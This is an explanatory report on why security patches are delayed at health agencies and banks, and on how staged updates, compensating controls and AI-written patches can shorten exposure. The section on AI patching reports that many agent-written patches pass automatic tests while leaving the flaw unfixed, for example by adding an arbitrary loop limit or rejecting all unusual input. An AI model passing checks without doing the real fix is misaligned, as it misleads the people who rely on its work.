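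Marsh McLennan's ratio of 2.19 means that firms aiming to patch high-severity flaws within a week had 54% fewer incidents. But if only 31% of incidents begin with a software flaw, as in Verizon's data, patching can't prevent 54% of them by keeping attackers out. Coalition's figure is easier to believe, since a 33% higher risk with an open critical flaw corresponds to a 25% lower risk without one, which is below Verizon's 31%.

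But patching can help after an attacker has got in by another route. About half of the flaws Microsoft fixed in November let an attacker gain extra privileges on a machine. An intruder who logs in with a receptionist's stolen password may need one of these flaws to reach the payroll server. Verizon's 31% covers only how attackers got in, so it leaves out breaches that a patch could have stopped after that.

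## What holds patches up in a regulated firm, and what shortens the exposure?

Installing a patch usually takes hours, but firms can spend weeks waiting for test results, approvals, and a time when they can switch the system off. They can avoid much of this wait by agreeing on approvals and tests before a patch arrives, and they can block attacks in the meantime. AI systems can now write a patch in under an hour, but many of these patches are wrong in ways that automatic checks miss. Writing patches faster also doesn't shorten a bank's wait for permission to restart a server.

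### Why a health agency patched late

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) studies the patching of 1,500 servers at an Australian state health agency, which had outsourced the patching of the servers' operating systems to a US multinational. The researchers analysed records of the two organisations' patching meetings from October 2016 to May 2021, and observed 66 of the meetings.

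Of 232 completed tasks, 132 overran the agency's own time limits and 57 did not. The researchers excluded the other 43, some because they were duplicates or had no end date. The records can't cover every patch, since 232 tasks in over four years is far too few for 1,500 servers. They probably cover mostly work that needed discussion, so they are better evidence of why patches are late than of how often.

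The researchers found 417 causes of delay across the 132 late tasks.

| Cause | Share of causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination | 24.9% | A request to move a server's patching slot had no answer after five weeks |
| Late information or other inputs | 16.8% | One team waits for another's scan report |
| Complicated or faulty patches | 13.7% | A patch conflicts with an old program |
| Work that needs a person | 13.4% | Staff spend 15–20 hours a month redoing schedules |
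| Too few people, or too little equipment or time | 9.6% | Only one overloaded expert can upgrade an old system |
| Organisational approvals and schedules | 7.4% | Management forbids changes at the end of the year |
| Limits on downtime | 6.0% | A patch needs more restarts than a four-hour slot allows |
| Limitations of tools | 4.6% | A scanner misses a vulnerability |
| Poor planning or execution | 3.6% | Nobody restarts the machine, so the patch has no effect |

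A late task had about three causes on average, so removing one of them often wouldn't have prevented the delay. If the researchers counted each cause only once per task, poor coordination affected 79% of the late tasks and limits on downtime affected 19%.

The 7.4% figure for approvals understates their importance, because the researchers counted waiting for hospitals to agree to downtime as poor coordination. The same category includes unclear ownership. Staff sometimes didn't know who was handling a related task, or missed the email saying who was.

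Just over half of the late tasks (54%) were delayed during deployment, when the teams install the patch and restart the machine. Another 15% were delayed during testing. Testing delays were longer, averaging 3.6 months.

Old systems caused some of the longest delays. Many ran critical medical services, so upgrading or replacing them was risky and expensive. In one case, the teams scheduled a week to upgrade an outdated web browser on some servers. It took almost 11 months, partly because somebody had to approve a price quote first.

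Outsourcing probably made coordination a bigger problem than it would be at a firm that patches its own servers. The researchers expect complicated patches, the need for human work and limits on downtime to cause delays in other sectors too, but think delays from approvals and staffing depend more on the organisation.

Banks have old systems too, and Moody's notes that banks must fix flaws in these without disrupting the systems connected to them. Banks also depend on their suppliers' patching. FS-ISAC advises them to treat it as a warning sign if a supplier has long approval cycles or depends on another vendor's patch schedule.

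### When an update does more harm than the flaw

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on customers' Windows machines. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, so staff had to repair them by hand.

Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. That included $1.94 billion at healthcare companies and $1.15 billion at banks. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. They scanned the hospitals' networks from the internet, so they couldn't confirm that CrowdStrike caused every outage.

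The faulty CrowdStrike update defined which kinds of attack the software should look for. It wasn't a security patch, and it reached even customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program, so more careful testing by banks and hospitals would not have helped. The outage is a better reason for vendors to release updates in stages than for customers to patch slowly.

Customers do still need to test patches, and FS-ISAC worries that a large number of fixes could make connected systems incompatible and disrupt financial services. How long a firm should test depends on the flaw. Suppose testing has a probability *q* of catching a fault that would cause an outage costing *C*. Waiting *d* days for the test adds a daily probability *r* of a breach costing *L*. Testing is worth the wait if

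*q* × *C* > *r* × *d* × *L*

Suppose testing a patch has a 1% chance of preventing a $2 million outage, so the test is worth $20,000. Suppose also that a breach would cost $6 million. If attackers are already using the flaw and the server is on the internet, the daily risk of a breach might be 0.1%. Each day of delay then has an expected cost of $6,000, so testing is worthwhile if it takes no more than about three days. For an unexploited flaw on an internal server, the daily risk might be 0.001%. The expected cost is then $60 a day, and the firm could wait most of a year.

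These numbers are invented, but they show why one deadline can't suit every flaw and why payment systems are hard to patch quickly. If an outage would cost $20 million, a month of testing would be justified even for the exploited flaw, but the bank would need to protect the server in some other way in the meantime.

### Automatic and staged updates

With a staged update, the firm or vendor installs the patch on a small group of machines, watches for problems, and then installs it on larger groups. If software does this automatically, nobody has to approve each step. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for such updates after the outage.

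Patching in stages also keeps services running. The health agency patched some servers while others carried the load, and kept backup servers to take over during restarts. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded these practices but didn't measure how much time the practices saved.

The first group to receive a patch has to be large and varied enough to reveal a fault. If a patch breaks one machine in 200, a group of 20 has only about a 10% chance of including one that breaks, while a group of 600 has a 95% chance. The group should also include some old servers, because a patch that works on new laptops may still break them.

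### Ranking flaws by exploitation

Firms can make time for urgent patches by postponing the rest, as CISA's deadlines allow. This works best for flaws in widely used products, where researchers are likely to notice attacks. It works less well for a bank's own programs, because their flaws normally don't appear in the KEV catalogue.

AI also makes it riskier to rank each flaw separately. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model was finding hundreds to thousands of low- and moderate-severity flaws at banks, and was very good at combining such flaws into a serious attack. A bank that postpones fixing every minor flaw may leave unpatched all the flaws such an attack needs. It could instead look for the flaw that several attacks depend on and fix that one first.

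### Compensating controls

A compensating control can protect a system before a patch exists or while the firm tests the patch. The firm can block the attack traffic, switch off the vulnerable feature, or restrict who can reach the machine. The firm can also limit what the machine can reach, so that an intruder who takes it over can't easily get into other systems.

Even an imperfect control can help a lot if it is applied early. Suppose a firm needs 30 days to patch, but blocks 90% of attacks from the end of the first day. The remaining 29 days carry as much risk as 2.9 unprotected days, so the total exposure is equivalent to 3.9 unprotected days. Patching on day 3 without a control would give 3 days, which is only slightly better. If the control blocks only half of the attacks, the total rises to 15.5 days.

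The calculation assumes that attackers don't adapt. A filter that blocks one version of an attack may let an altered version through, so switching off the vulnerable feature is usually safer than filtering its traffic. To write a filter, the firm also has to know how the attack works. Citrix first said that its June 2026 gateway flaw could make the device unstable. That description would have been a poor basis for a filter meant to stop attackers from running code.

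Temporary controls can also become permanent. Once the immediate danger has passed, the firm has less reason to schedule the awkward patch, and someone may later remove the filter without knowing why it was there. Each control therefore needs an owner and an end date.

### Retiring old systems

Replacing an old system removes its current flaws and any that researchers would have found later. It can also speed up other patches, because staff no longer have to check whether each patch will break the old system. For the firm with 20 independent systems, each with a 9% chance of an open KEV, retiring ten would lower the chance of at least one open KEV from 85% to 61%.

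The only evidence that removing unsupported software prevents breaches is a correlation in Coalition's insurance claims. Firms that keep such software may also neglect other things, which could explain some of the correlation.

Replacing old systems is also slow and expensive. Moody's expects it to take money from new products at some banks. During the change, a bank may have to run both the old and new systems and keep both secure. If one department still needs a report from the old system, the bank may never switch it off.

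### Patches written by AI

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic patching in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68% of those planted and 80% of those found). The teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

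These totals combine all seven systems, so a firm that used only one would get fewer patches. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition, counted 25 flaws and 12 patches.

Zhang and colleagues also gave two general-purpose patching agents the same planted flaws. Experts checked the patches that had passed every automatic test and found that between 38% and 46% were still wrong. Some stopped a program from looping forever by adding an arbitrary limit, without fixing the cause. Another changed how the program handled links inside compressed archives.

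In the competition, 16–21% of the patches from two of the more accurate teams were wrong. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several attacks, fed the patched program large amounts of random input, or had a model review the patch. These checks probably helped, but the teams' systems also differed from the two agents in other ways.

Three tests from 2026 found similar problems. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real bugs. *PatchBench* (2026) covers 213 tasks from 32 open-source projects, and *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) summarises its results. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,080 patches for six complicated flaws.

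| Test | Stopped the supplied attack or crash | Fixed the flaw without breaking anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, newest model tested | About 90% | About 61% |
| *PatchBench*, best agent | No figure | 59% |
| 1Password, average of two models | 86%, in a later review | 26% |

The middle column is much higher because an AI system can stop one attack without removing the flaw. In one example from Pogorelec, a patch for PHP rejected any unusual input. This stopped the crash but also broke legitimate requests. A bank that checked only for the crash would have thought the patch was good.

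The last column isn't perfectly reliable either. For Northwestern's bugs, it shows how often a patch passed the software maintainers' own tests. Pogorelec reports that the testing system rejected one correct patch because the AI's test clashed with the maintainers' test file.

1Password's 26% success rate is too low for ordinary flaws, because 1Password chose flaws that needed changes in several places. Wheeler also cites a review that found 1Password had, in some prompts, told the AI to apply the wrong fix or forbidden it to test its work. With only correct guidance, the success rate was 31%. The 86% figure comes from the same review, but its author acknowledged that blocking the supplied attack isn't the same as a full repair.

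All these tests came out before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so the best current models may do better. But progress in breaking into networks doesn't guarantee equal progress in patching, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a patch has to stop every variation and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

The accuracy of AI-generated patches matters mainly because people spend time reviewing them. 1Password paid between $2 and $3 to generate and automatically check each patch. If an expert needed four hours to judge each one, finding a good patch would take about 15 hours at a success rate of 26%, and about seven hours at 59%. If the expert could write the patch in six hours, the AI would save no time at either success rate.

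Researchers reviewed every patch from CodeMender, Google's patching system, before submitting it. CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*).

In July 2026 Google began attaching CodeMender's patches to bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free testing service for open-source software. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that Google's engineers still review the proposed patches. It doesn't report how many patches maintainers accept, which would be the best measure of whether the service saves work.

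Google also offered CodeMender to businesses that month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, the agent attacks a copy of the customer's program to check that a flaw is exploitable, then proposes a tested fix for developers to review.

A bank can use such a tool on programs it wrote and on open-source code it has adapted. It normally can't use one to patch Windows or a supplier's closed product, because it doesn't have the source code. For these, AI helps only if the vendor uses it to release the patch sooner. The bank still has to test the patch, get approval and restart its machines.

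### What banks changed in 2026

In May 2026 a handful of the largest US banks had access to Claude Mythos Preview and were hurrying to fix the flaws it found. Reuters reports that in some cases they were patching flaws within days, where previously they might have taken weeks. Its sources also said that banks might have to take systems offline more often, though they would try to limit the disruption.

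This suggests that large banks can patch much faster when they consider it urgent, but it doesn't show that their usual speed has changed. The account comes from unnamed sources and covers only some of the repairs. Moody's 69-day median for banks is based on data from before these banks had the model, so newer scans could show whether the improvement was general.

S&P Global (2026) reports that eurozone banks still had no access to the model on 8 May. The Dutch bank ING was working with suppliers that had access to introduce compensating controls immediately. It was also reviewing how to shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it, but gave no target.

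Reuters' sources said that smaller banks lacked the money and processing power to use Mythos. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Anthropic's most capable widely available model. At those prices, a scan that used 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $3,750. Even a small bank could afford one such scan, but it might not be able to afford repeated scans of many programs.

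Skilled staff may be harder to find. A senior manager at CrowdStrike told Reuters that its team spent an entire weekend working out how to use the model before looking for bugs. A small bank would also need people to check the findings and repair the flaws. Larger banks have helped by sharing what they learned, which is most useful for flaws in products that small banks also use.

The price of the model is less of an obstacle now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but small banks still have to do the repairs.

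### From a monthly cycle to three days

Suppose a bank has to patch a flaw in its remote-access gateway. The monthly cycle in the table follows the health agency's time limits for each stage, which allow four weeks to install a patch. The split of the last two weeks and the times for the emergency route are invented.

| Step | Monthly cycle | Emergency route | What saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the patch and download it | 2 days | 2 hours | Automatic alerts |
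| Find and rank the affected machines | 5 days | 6 hours | A current list of machines and their owners |
| Test the patch | 7 days | 24 hours | Testing only essential functions |
| Get approval and wait for a slot | 13 days 20 hours | 12 hours | Approval agreed in advance |
| Install the patch and restart | 4 hours | 4 hours | Nothing |
| Check the service and confirm the flaw is gone | 8 hours | 8 hours | Nothing |
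| **Total** | **28 days 8 hours** | **56 hours** | |

The emergency route saves the bank 26 days over the monthly cycle, about half of them because the bank agrees on the approval in advance. Shorter testing saves six days but is the riskiest change. The last two steps take 12 hours on either route, which is 2% of the monthly cycle but 21% of the emergency route.

On the emergency route, the bank installs the patch by hour 48. If attackers start using the flaw one day after the patch comes out, the gateway is exposed to them for one day instead of 27. The bank can reduce the exposure further by restricting access to the gateway at hour 8, when it knows which machines are affected.

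If attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out, the bank also has to check for intruders, as in CISA's triage. This check adds work to the emergency route, and the monthly cycle often leaves it out.

The bank has 16 hours to spare before a three-day deadline, which isn't enough to repeat the 24-hour test if the first one finds a fault. The bank would then have to keep access restricted and patch late, or install a patch it knows may cause an outage. If a supplier runs the gateway, the bank can't install the patch, so its contract needs to set a deadline for the supplier.

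A firm can use the emergency route for only a limited number of flaws. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 KEVs to patch in 2025, or about one every three weeks. If each takes 60 hours of staff time, together they take 960 hours a year, about half of one full-time job. A bank that used the emergency route for ten times as many flaws would need about five full-time staff and would start a new three-day exercise every two or three days.
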